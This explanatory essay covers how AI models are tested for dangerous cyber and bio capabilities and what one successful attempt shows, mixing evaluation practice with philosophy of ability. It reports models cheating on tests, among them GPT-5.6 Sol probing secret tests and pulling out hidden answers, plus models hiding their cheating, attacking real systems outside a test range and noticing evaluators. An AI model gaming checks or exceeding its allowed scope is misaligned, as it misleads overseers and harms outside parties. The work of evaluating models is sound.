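# What one successful demonstration reveals about an AI model's dangerous capability

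## How evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping someone make a biological weapon. Most models tested this way are large language models, programs that produce text and can also operate a computer when other software runs their text as commands. AI developers use these tests to decide what protections a model needs before release. Governments and independent organisations run them too.

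The results are often mixed. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview ten tries at taking over a simulated company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model succeeded three times, and that no model had succeeded before. Those three successes support the modest conclusion that the model broke into this network. The much larger conclusion that criminals can now use it to break into companies may be true, but it needs a good deal more evidence.

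*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides a capability test into the capability of interest, a task that stands in for it, the system under test and its settings, a criterion for success, a metric that turns outcomes into a number, and an analysis of that number. The framework excludes studies of how AI systems affect people and institutions after release, which need different methods.

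### An invented task from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can steal data from a small firm. She builds a simulated network for a fictional haulage company, consisting of an employee's laptop, a server for the internal wiki, and a payroll database. To leave a way in, she runs the wiki on old software with a known flaw and puts a file on its server containing a password that also opens the database. She hides a random string of characters, called the flag, in the database. Security professionals call this kind of exercise a capture-the-flag challenge, and they call a simulated network for practising attacks a cyber range.

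In the opening prompt, she tells the model that it controls the laptop, that it may attack only the other two machines, and that its goal is to report the flag.

A language model only produces text, so she places it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and lets it act in a loop. The model writes a command, such as one that scans the network for other machines. The scaffold runs the command on the laptop and returns the output, and the model writes its next command in response. When the record grows too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. This continues until the model submits the right flag, gives up, or uses up its token budget, the amount of text it may read and write, which here is ten million tokens. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. One complete run, from the prompt to any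 of these endings, is called an attempt.

Scoring needs no human judgement: a short program compares the string that the model submitted with the flag in the database.

She makes ten attempts and resets the network after each. The model gets the flag in two. In five, it takes over the wiki server but runs out of budget without opening the file with the password. In two more, it finds the wiki but can't break in. In the last, it finds the wiki, tries one attack and gives up. She reports that the model solved the task in 2 of 10 attempts and reached an average of 2.1 of 4 milestones (finding the wiki, taking over its server, finding the password, reading the database). A news story might leave out the eight failures and report only that an AI stole a company's payroll.

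Real evaluations follow the same plan on a larger scale. The network that Mythos Preview took over is a range called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model made ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the scaffold in the range's original evaluation as a standard agent loop with some extra cyber tools and the security tools of Kali Linux, an operating system that professional testers use. The prompts are similar too. OpenAI (2026), the developer of the GPT models, described an AISI test from July 2026 in which the evaluators told models to act as cybersecurity experts in a capture-the-flag exercise, named the networks the models could attack and listed several systems as out of scope.

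Invented tasks no longer always include a planted way in. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, has none. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) covers tests of three OpenAI models on this range. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but the two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded every time a run finished.

The reported number also depends on how the evaluator combines the results of repeated attempts. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests models for developers, reports that the model succeeded at least once on nine of ten attack scenarios, and that its average success rate across the same ten was 59%. A reader who sees only "nine out of ten" could mistake it for a measure of reliability, but a scenario the model solved once counts the same in that figure as one it solved every time.

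### Why attempts at the same task differ

The ten attempts at the payroll database began from the same prompt on the same network but ended differently, mainly because language models generate text by sampling. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities.

After scanning the network, the model might give a probability of 0.6 to text that begins an attack on the wiki, 0.3 to text that begins an attack on the database, and 0.1 to everything else. It attacks the wiki in most attempts, but in some it starts guessing database passwords. Because each new token depends on all the text before it, the model can then keep guessing passwords for hours. A long attempt involves many of these random choices, and although most don't affect the result, a few determine it.

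A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the top one. This reduces the variation but doesn't reliably remove it, because tiny numerical differences in the hardware can change which token comes out on top when two are almost equally likely, and the simulated machines don't always respond at the same speed.

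The success rate, written *p*, is the probability that a single attempt at a given task succeeds under stated conditions. Evaluators cannot observe *p* directly, so they estimate it from test results. Two successes in ten attempts give only a rough estimate, because a model with a true rate of 10% or 40% could easily produce the same tally. One success with no record of the other attempts shows little about *p* except that it is above zero.

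### Elicitation, threat models and thresholds

The words "under stated conditions" matter in that definition because the same model's success rate changes with the prompt, the tools and the budget. Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, better tools, larger budgets or further training.

The budget alone can have a large effect on whether a model succeeds. AISI and Irregular both found that success rates on their private cyber tasks kept rising as they let attempts run longer, with larger gains for newer models. Both also found that models solved some of the harder tasks only late in a long run. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI deliberately capped a set of shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over several years. The institute acknowledges that this cap and its simple scaffold understate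 what the models can do. A model's failure at 2.5 million tokens is therefore weak evidence that it would fail at 100 million.

METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI models can do autonomously, advises evaluators to review a model's failed attempts and correct the failures that a little more work would have fixed. It warns that this form of elicitation can underestimate a model if an easily fixable limitation doesn't appear as a specific failure, or overestimate it if evaluators mistake a real failure for a spurious one.

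How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat model, which describes who might cause harm, how, and with what resources. For the payroll task, it might describe a criminal with a few hundred dollars and a stolen laptop that is still logged in to the company's network. Evaluators worried about a foreign intelligence service trying to shut down a power grid would need a different task and a much larger budget.

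Developers use capability thresholds to connect test results to decisions. These are levels of dangerous capability at which developers have said they will apply stronger safeguards. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains in plain terms that a model at that level can, given the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step".

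### Who runs the tests, and with what access

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all test their own models for dangerous capabilities. As developers, they have their models before anyone else and can alter them as they like. Outside evaluators depend on what a developer gives them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that, since GPT-4, the company has let independent groups test early checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its release.

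AISI has tested many of these models, sometimes with unusual access. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports that the models' cyber safeguards were disabled for the recent Zero Energy runs, so the results don't describe the public versions. Evaluators ask for this because a refusal would hide the capability they want to measure. The access can also be brief. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for only four days, from 10 to 13 November, for a task on which the median successful run took 15.4 hours (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

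The institute also can't count on getting access to models. It has no legal power to make companies share them and relies on goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI might hold back new models too. The November test shows that OpenAI, at least, had not ended the institute's access.

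Other groups specialise. Irregular tests offensive cyber skills, and METR works on autonomy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave it their most capable internal models along with the raw chains of thought, the text a model produces before it answers. Evaluators can use that text to see how a model succeeded or whether it recognised the test. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon greeted "evaluators" in its chain of thought. The model misbehaved less than its predecessors, but Apollo put less trust in that finding because the model remarked much more often on being tested.

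Nobody can test whether a model could help make a biological weapon by letting it carry out the whole task. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, consists of questions about fixing laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* cites an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists who had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. A right answer shows useful knowledge, but the gap between answering correctly and producing a weapon is larger than the gap between stealing a flag in a hacking exercise and stealing a real database.

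The tests themselves carry some risk. In the July 2026 evaluation, AISI gave the models live internet access so that they could fetch tools as a real attacker would, and some models acted against real systems and accounts outside the range. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of every run. Those limits are also part of the test conditions, so they can matter when comparing results from before and after the pause.

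### Four claims that one success may support

People use a single successful attempt to support at least four different claims. Each needs more evidence than the one before it.

The smallest claim a successful demonstration supports is that this model, with this scaffold and budget, captured this flag on this network. The evidence is the record of the attempt, plus some checking that the model reached the flag by attacking the network and not by accident through a fault in the set-up.

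Showing that a model can repeat a success takes more attempts than showing that it can succeed once. Evaluators also need to state clearly which conditions the claim covers, including the model checkpoint. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier checkpoint. It also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to solve. Both checkpoints have the same name, so someone who knew only that name would have expected the same results from them.

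More attempts on the same range can't establish that an attacker could succeed with the model, because the missing evidence concerns the attacker and the target. AISI directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it a foothold in the network. No one was defending that network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could "at least" attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access to them, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Results on Zero Energy resolve part of that uncertainty, since its security controls are stronger. Money also seems to be a small obstacle, as Constantin gives a median cost of $168 for each GPT-6.2 Astra solve. But the safeguards were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave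 the model a head start. A criminal would have to get past the safeguards or find a model without them, and then avoid being noticed by the victim's staff.

The largest claim someone could draw from a demonstration is that the model has crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI's Critical level refers to many well-protected systems, and a cyber range is only one system, so the relevant evidence is success across many targets. Irregular tested for this breadth by giving GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. The model solved 86, but none in the hardest category. Whether a record like that meets OpenAI's definition is partly a judgement about what words such as "many" and "well-protected" mean, and more testing won't settle that.

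This ordering is based on evidence and does not strictly hold as a matter of logic. OpenAI's definition assumes the right tools and access, so a model could cross the threshold even if its safeguards stopped every criminal from using it. An attacker might also do serious damage with a model well below the threshold if the target is weak enough.

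## Whether doing something once shows the ability to do it

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether one success proves an ability, mostly using examples from sport and games. People often see a success and still doubt the ability. When a beginner hits the bullseye with his first dart, his friends don't believe that he can hit bullseyes. Yet it seems perverse to deny that a model can break into a simulated network when it has already done so. The dispute matters for AI testing because a successful demonstration is a fact about one attempt, while developers and governments act on the claim that the model has the ability.

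### Success and control

In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan imagines a stranger, who might be an expert or a fool, running into the sea with a surfboard as a great wave rises. If he rides the wave to the shore, onlookers seem forced to admit that he was able to. The philosopher J. L. Austin held the same view about a golfer who sinks a putt. He wrote that, at least in ordinary English, "it follows merely from the premise" that the golfer has the ability to do it. Boylan gives the name Success to the principle that doing something entails being able to do it. The principle implies that if I can't hit the bullseye on this throw, I won't, which explains why it sounds absurd to say that I can't but I will.

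The opposing view is that ability requires control. A surfer who says, before entering the water, that he can ride a particular wave is making a strong claim, because he implies that the outcome is up to him. Riding the wave once by luck doesn't show that he has that control.

Boylan turns this intuition into a counterexample. A bad darts player never misses the board, but when he aims for the top or bottom half, he regularly hits the other one. He knows that his next dart will land in one of the two halves. If success entails ability, then either he can hit the top on this throw or he can hit the bottom, and neither seems true. Dividing the board into a million tiny regions makes the result stranger, because the dart will land in one of them and he would have to be able to hit that particular region.

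Boylan argues that the truth of an ability claim can depend on when someone makes it. "I can hit the top" is true if something the player could try would settle that the dart lands there, false if everything he could try would settle that it doesn't, and indeterminate otherwise. An expert with a surefire shot can hit the bullseye, and a player whose every throw misses the board can't. For a bad player who might get lucky, the claim is indeterminate before the throw. Once the dart has hit the top, that outcome is settled, so it is now true that he was able to hit the top on that throw. Past success therefore proves past ability, but a future success ensures only that the claim isn't false beforehand.

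Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, defends the success principle with a different kind of evidence, people's judgements about probability. Susie is a small child who throws darts wildly and hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. The chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock seems to be 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, since everyone knows Susie has no control over where her dart lands.

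Mandelkern tests whether people who answer 0.1% are only estimating the chance that Susie will hit the bullseye. He supposes that there is a 50% chance she doesn't throw. The chance that she will hit the bullseye then falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it stays at 0.1%. He uses the same method on a puzzle from the philosopher Anthony Kenny, in which a player draws a card at random from a shuffled pack. Kenny thought it false that she can draw a red card and also false that she can draw a black one. Mandelkern replies that each claim has a probability of one half, so the only problem is that nobody knows which is true.

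These judgements come from Mandelkern's own intuitions and some informal polling, which is thin evidence for a general theory of ability, but they fit the practice of testing models rather well. On his view, the chance that someone can do something on a given occasion normally equals the chance that she would succeed if she tried. For a model attempting a task under fixed conditions, that chance is the success rate *p*.

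### Ability on one occasion and ability in general

Boylan and Mandelkern both write about ability on a particular occasion, which philosophers call specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* explains the term with the example of a trained tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball. When she is miles from the court without a racquet, she lacks that specific ability but still has the general ability to serve.

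Mandelkern expects everyone to agree that doing something once doesn't prove a general ability, and he thinks general ability may well involve control. So the dispute over flukes is less of an obstacle for evaluators than it first appears. If a model takes over a network on its third attempt, it follows that it was able to do so on that attempt. But even a firm defender of the success principle doesn't think that one success entails the general claim that the model can take over similar networks.

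Some philosophers think ability comes in degrees. In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) holds that someone has an ability if they succeed in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations. A darts player who would hit the bullseye in 60% of those situations has more of the ability than one who would hit it in 20%. A single bullseye shows only that the proportion is above zero, not that it is sufficient. What counts as sufficient depends on the context, so 20% might be enough in a pub but not in a professional tournament.

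Mandelkern objects to accounts on which ability requires a good chance of success. These accounts imply we could be certain that Susie is unable to hit the bullseye at three o'clock, even though we give her a 0.1% chance of hitting it. The objection is strong for single throws but much weaker against a proportional account of general ability, and general ability is what evaluators usually want to know about.

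Evaluators have a harder time deciding which situations to count. For the invented payroll task, they could count only repeat attempts on the same simulated network, which differ mainly in the model's random choices. They could also include other haulage companies, some with up-to-date wiki software and no password left in a file. A model might succeed in 20% of the narrow set and almost never in the wide one. The right set depends on the threat model, not the definition of ability, because the situations that matter are the ones a real attacker would face.

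### What it means for a model to "try"

Theories of ability usually refer to what people choose, intend or try to do, and it isn't obvious that a language model does any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves the word "ability" for agents. Under that usage, a glass has a disposition to break, not an ability to break. In ordinary speech, though, people also say that machines are able to do things. Mandelkern considers an elevator that has a 70% chance of working normally when loaded with three thousand pounds. It seems right to say that there is a 70% chance that the elevator is able to carry that weight, even though the person who loads it is the one trying to do something.

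In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". This adapts an old analysis of human ability, which holds that a person is able to do something if she would do it were she to try. A model counts as trying to do something when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that end. Trying in this sense requires no will or effort, and Harding and Sharadin leave open whether models are agents.

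They propose changing the input to test whether a model is trying to do a task. If it is trying to add two numbers, its answer should change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording does. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it would have given the same answer for 24 and 34, so it wasn't trying to add.

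An evaluator could run a similar test on the payroll task. The model's attack should change if she replaces the wiki software with a version that has a different flaw, but not if she only renames the haulage company. Two attempts will rarely match word for word, so she would have to compare the method of attack. Harding and Sharadin present their test as one option among several. They accept that behaviour alone may not show what an output is directed at, and that researchers may need to examine a model's internal workings.

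Their definition separates competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Someone who can tell a Ming vase from a forgery may fail in a badly lit room without having lost the skill. A model that refuses to attack the wiki hasn't tried, so its refusal is no evidence that it would fail. Harding and Sharadin advise evaluators to discard such outputs and measure reliability on the remaining attempts. If a filter blocked every harmful output, the model and filter together would lack the capability, but the model itself would still have it. Evaluators rely on this distinction when they ask developers to switch off safeguards before a test. It is also one reason a success is stronger evidence of ability than a failure is of inability.

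Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could ever get a model to try to write an exploit, a program that uses a security flaw to take control of a machine. It would be natural to say that the training had removed the capability. But perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, and then the definition would count it as capable. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge the problem and mention a possible amendment. They regard the case as hypothetical for now, because users have found prompts that get around safety training.

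The definition also allows evaluators to search for conditions that suit the model, because the model only has to succeed reliably when it tries under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and scaffold. Requiring the model to try rules out conditions in which the prompt contains the answer and the model repeats it. But a capability that appears only under one elaborate scaffold is narrower than the word "capable" suggests. Carro and colleagues use Harding and Sharadin's idea of background conditions in their own framework.

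### Definitions that set a minimum success rate

Harding and Sharadin don't say how often a model must succeed to count as reliable. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) set thresholds in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, a study of how models learn to solve problems in invented algebraic systems. They count a model as capable of solving a problem if it succeeds at least 12.5% of the time, and as incapable if it succeeds less than about 2.3% of the time. They call anything in between a "transitional" state.

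They chose 12.5% because a model with that success rate gets, on average, one right answer in eight tries. They want the cut-off to separate stable capability from "lucky guesses". The lower figure comes from the statistical rule of thumb that if 128 tries produce no success, the true rate is probably below 3 in 128.

Both cut-offs depend on how many tries the researchers allowed. A team that ran a thousand tries without a success could use the same rule to set the lower cut-off at 0.3%. Most people wouldn't call a model reliable just for meeting the upper cut-off, because a model that succeeds 12.5% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing eight times in a row.

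*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It defines a capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, so the outcome of one item can't establish it. This definition suits the paper's purpose of finding weaknesses that developers can fix with new training data, because a developer shouldn't retrain a model over one odd failure.

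Definitions like these are less suitable for dangerous capabilities. A lock pick that opens one lock in fifty would count as incapable by Wang and colleagues' standard, but a burglar with time to try many locks undisturbed might still find it useful.

### From "it did it" to "it is capable of it"

One success can still be strong evidence of a general capability, even though it doesn't entail one. The argument runs like this:

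1. The model produced an output that completed the task.
2. A model without the relevant competence would almost never produce such an output by chance.
3. The output didn't come from a leaked answer, a copied solution or a fault in the test.
4. The best explanation is therefore that the model has the competence the task requires.
5. The same model keeps that competence when an evaluator runs it again under the same conditions.
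6. So the model is capable of the task, in the sense that it would succeed again at a rate well above chance.

Concluding that a model has an ability because it succeeded once is an inference to the best explanation, and it can be wrong even when the model did complete the task. Ruling out leaks, copying and faults requires carefully checking the record of the attempt. Assuming that competence persists is safer for models than for people. A golfer gets tired and can never replay the same putt, but an evaluator can load the same checkpoint, reset the network and run the attempt again.

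The remaining question is whether a success was due to chance. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that test scores never measure capability directly, because interpreting them requires some theory of what capability is. One theory they describe, from educational testing, uses two error rates. The guess probability is the chance of a right answer without the necessary skills, and the slip probability is the chance of a wrong answer despite having them. How strongly a single success indicates capability depends heavily on the guess probability, as three cases show.

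Suppose someone trying to log in to an account types eight lower-case letters at random and happens to enter a working password. Her chance of success was about one in 209 billion. Boylan and Mandelkern could both agree that she was able to log in on that occasion. But she has no competence at breaking into accounts, and her next try will almost certainly fail. Harding and Sharadin make a similar point with an imaginary model that picks every token at random, whatever the prompt. It has some chance of producing any text, including a working exploit, but they conclude that very few claims about its capabilities are true.

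We know the typist was lucky only because luck is part of the example. An evaluator who saw her enter the correct password on the first try, without knowing how she chose it, should suspect that she had seen it somewhere. An improbable success is evidence against luck when another explanation would make it much less surprising.

A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options has a 25% chance of being right. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack the knowledge to answer, and that a model with the knowledge still answers incorrectly 10% of the time. After one right answer, she should be about 78% confident that the model has the knowledge. If she had initially been only 10% confident, she should now be about 29% confident. One right answer is therefore weak evidence, and evaluators use other measures to screen out guessing, such as requiring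 repeated success.

Suppose a model writes a working exploit of three hundred lines. It is fairer to compare this with the work of a model that writes fluent, plausible code but doesn't understand the flaw than with random typing, since nobody thinks language models choose tokens blindly. The model that doesn't understand the flaw would still get most of the lines right, because much of any program is routine, such as loading libraries, opening a connection and printing error messages.

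The exploit also depends on choices that must be exactly right, such as how many bytes to send, which function to call and in what order to make requests. Suppose there are 40 such choices, all independent, and the fluent but ignorant model gets each one right half the time. It will get all 40 right about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. If it gets each one right a quarter of the time, it will get all 40 right about once in a trillion trillion attempts.

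The more generous of these figures gives an ignorant model about a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a working exploit by luck, compared with 25% for the multiple-choice question. After one success, even an evaluator who began 99.9% sure that the model lacked the skill, and who thought that a skilled model would succeed only 10% of the time, should favour skill over luck by about a hundred million to one. Luck remains an unlikely explanation even if the model made many attempts and only the best was reported. A million attempts by the ignorant model would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a single working exploit, whereas four guesses at a four-option question produce one right answer on average.

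These numbers are only illustrations, and the choices in real code aren't independent. A model that follows a familiar template may get ten of them right at once, so the number of independent choices could be much smaller than 40. Length by itself proves little, because if 299 lines are routine and the exploit depends on one number with sixteen possible values, a guess will work one time in sixteen. A long output is strong evidence when it contains many specific details that all have to be right together.

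The same multiplication applies to attacks with many steps. Wang and colleagues use it to explain why a model can handle every part of a problem and still almost never solve the whole. If a model has a 30% chance of success at each of five independent steps, it completes all five 0.24% of the time. At 70% a step, it completes them about 17% of the time. At 50% a step, it would get through the 32 steps of The Last Ones about once in four billion attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, which corresponds to an average success rate of about 96% a step, if the steps are independent and each step's rate includes any retries.

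Retries complicate the argument, because the scaffold shows the model the result of each command. If the model gets an error message whenever a choice is wrong, it can find the right combination of 40 choices with four options each in about 100 tries, even if it starts by guessing. I wouldn't call the result a fluke, since the same method should work again wherever the error messages are equally helpful. Someone who can try every four-digit code on a door without being locked out also has a real, if unimpressive, way of getting in.

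An evaluator can often tell from the transcript whether a model reasoned its way to the exploit or found it by trial and error. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) supports looking beyond the final result. The study examined transcripts from tests whose scores no longer separate models well, and found information about capability throughout them. In some domains, that information was in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in the messages they wrote.

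Even in the exploit case, ruling out luck as the reason the exploit worked doesn't establish the model's success rate. The model might have succeeded only because it happened to open the right file early, which it does in, say, one attempt out of fifty. Competence would then explain why the exploit worked, and luck would explain why this attempt succeeded when others failed.

### Which sense of ability matters for danger

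A claim that a model is dangerous is partly a claim about what people could do with it in future. The specific ability that Boylan and Mandelkern discuss is too narrow for this, because it concerns a single occasion. Control is too strict a standard, because an attacker doesn't need a model that succeeds whenever he wants it to. The relevant ability is general competence under conditions that an attacker could arrange, with a success rate high enough to be useful given the number of attempts he can make. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by saying that the required reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities we may be concerned if there is even one situation in which the model exhibits them.

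An attacker can profit from a fluke, and a company whose payroll database has been stolen is no better off if the thief was lucky. This is a good reason to reject control as the standard for danger, but not every fluke shows that further attacks are likely to succeed. The random typist could empty the bank account she got into, but the bank has no reason to prepare for others like her, because the next one faces the same odds of one in 209 billion.

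Even if a model needed some luck to write a working exploit, an attacker can save the code and use it on other servers with the same flaw without needing the model to succeed again.

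## Whether the recorded success was genuine

A model is unlikely to produce a working exploit full of exact details by luck, but it can reach the flag without the skill the test is meant to measure. The scoring program for the invented payroll task only compares two strings, so it would give the same score to a model that broke into the database and to one that found the flag in a file the evaluator had forgotten to delete.

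### Ways to pass without the capability

A forgotten file is only one possible cause of a false success on the payroll task. The model might have tampered with the scoring program so that it accepted any answer. If the evaluator had published the task, the model might have seen the solution in its training data. The scoring program might have had a bug that made it accept an empty string. Or a colleague might have typed a hint when the model was struggling and left this out of the report.

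Most of these have happened in real tests. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test records for cheating and published its findings in late 2025. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge using a flag or walkthrough posted online, and one in which the older o3 did. Models had also found a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file.

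CAISI found a different problem on CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. One task required a carefully built request that would send a server into an endless loop. GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server was down, so it recorded a success.

Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. Every model in its Cybench records tried to guess a flag at least once, and none of the guesses worked. The UK's AISI later found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models were tested and that GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%.

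Human help is harder to find in a log because people may have given it outside the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that when people search for security flaws with AI, a human researcher usually directs the model toward promising code and away from dead ends. Someone who reports only that "the AI found the flaw" leaves out this help. In its own tests of GPT-6 Astra on real software, OpenAI let its experts supervise for safety and check the results but barred them from giving the model ideas.

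False successes matter most on hard tasks. Suppose a model cheats undetected in 4% of its attempts at any task. On an easy task that it solves honestly 80% of the time, fewer than one in twenty recorded successes are false. On a hard task that it solves honestly 1% of the time, four in five are false. The successes that attract the most attention are those where a model does something no model has done before, and these almost always come from hard tasks.

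### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks. It usually summarizes a model's results on this suite as a 50% time horizon, the task length at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert takes, so it indicates difficulty, and the model may finish a two-hour task much faster.

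METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to task length. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

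METR considers a model to be cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same simple scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its early submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

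METR normally counts attempts in which the model cheated as failures, which gave GPT-5.6 a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). That put it roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. Dropping those attempts raised the estimate to 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes raised it to over 270 hours, which would mean the model could do tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

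The estimates are so far apart because the curve depends heavily on the longest tasks. Suppose a model succeeds in 90% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 40% of attempts at 16-hour tasks. A curve like METR's then crosses 50% at about 10 hours. Now suppose that counting cheating as success raises the 40% to 75%. The odds of success then fall from 9 to 1 at one hour to 3 to 1 at 16 hours. The curve extends this trend, so the odds fall to a third again when tasks become another 16 times longer, reaching 1 to 1, or 50%, at 256 hours. In this invented example, changing how the longest tasks are scored multiplies the horizon by about 25. METR had already warned in May that its suite couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

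None of the three ways of scoring is clearly right. Marking cheating as failure may be too harsh, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Marking it as success assumes that the model would always have managed without the shortcut. Dropping the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. It also overstates the ability of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, because most of the dropped attempts would otherwise have been failures. Even the estimate of 11.3 hours is too high if METR missed some of the cheating.

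METR concluded that none of these numbers was a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models at software and research tasks, would not enable fully automated AI research, and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based these judgements on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable basis, but a trend is least helpful for spotting a model that departs from it. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result of OpenAI's review.

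In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Longer tasks reduce the need to extrapolate, but a model can cheat on those too.

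### Memory, clues and a faulty grader in the tests of GPT-6 Astra

A model that remembers an answer from training may pass a test without breaking any rule. OpenAI found a case of this on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into a working exploit. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, though the benchmark gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds.

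In one task, OpenAI gave Astra the description and patch for a V8 flaw catalogued in 2023. Astra failed to exploit it, but recalled a different V8 flaw, catalogued in 2024, and used that one to run code of its choice on the target. The success was genuine in that Astra did take control of the program, and an attacker facing an equally old copy of V8 wouldn't care which flaw worked. But it didn't show that Astra could exploit the flaw it had been given, and it is little evidence that Astra could exploit flaws it has never read about. OpenAI warned that memory of old flaws may have inflated the whole score.

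OpenAI then built a new test set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra gained control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. These were again not the flaws OpenAI had given it, but Astra is very unlikely to have remembered flaws that no one had published. It may well have relied on general techniques from older exploits, but human experts do that too, and the techniques would be just as useful to an attacker.

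A biology test in the same system card contained an accidental clue. For each question, the model had to identify which of five proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target would actually do so. There was always exactly one, but the instructions didn't include this fact. Some interim versions of Astra inferred it from a variable name in the test environment that included "single_true". If an answer must name exactly the right proteins, a blind guess has a 1 in 31 chance of being correct when there could be anywhere from one to five, and a 1 in 5 chance when the guesser knows there is only one. The clue can't have inflated the final model's score, which was zero. OpenAI found the problem by reading transcripts, the full logs of attempts, and has since retired the test.

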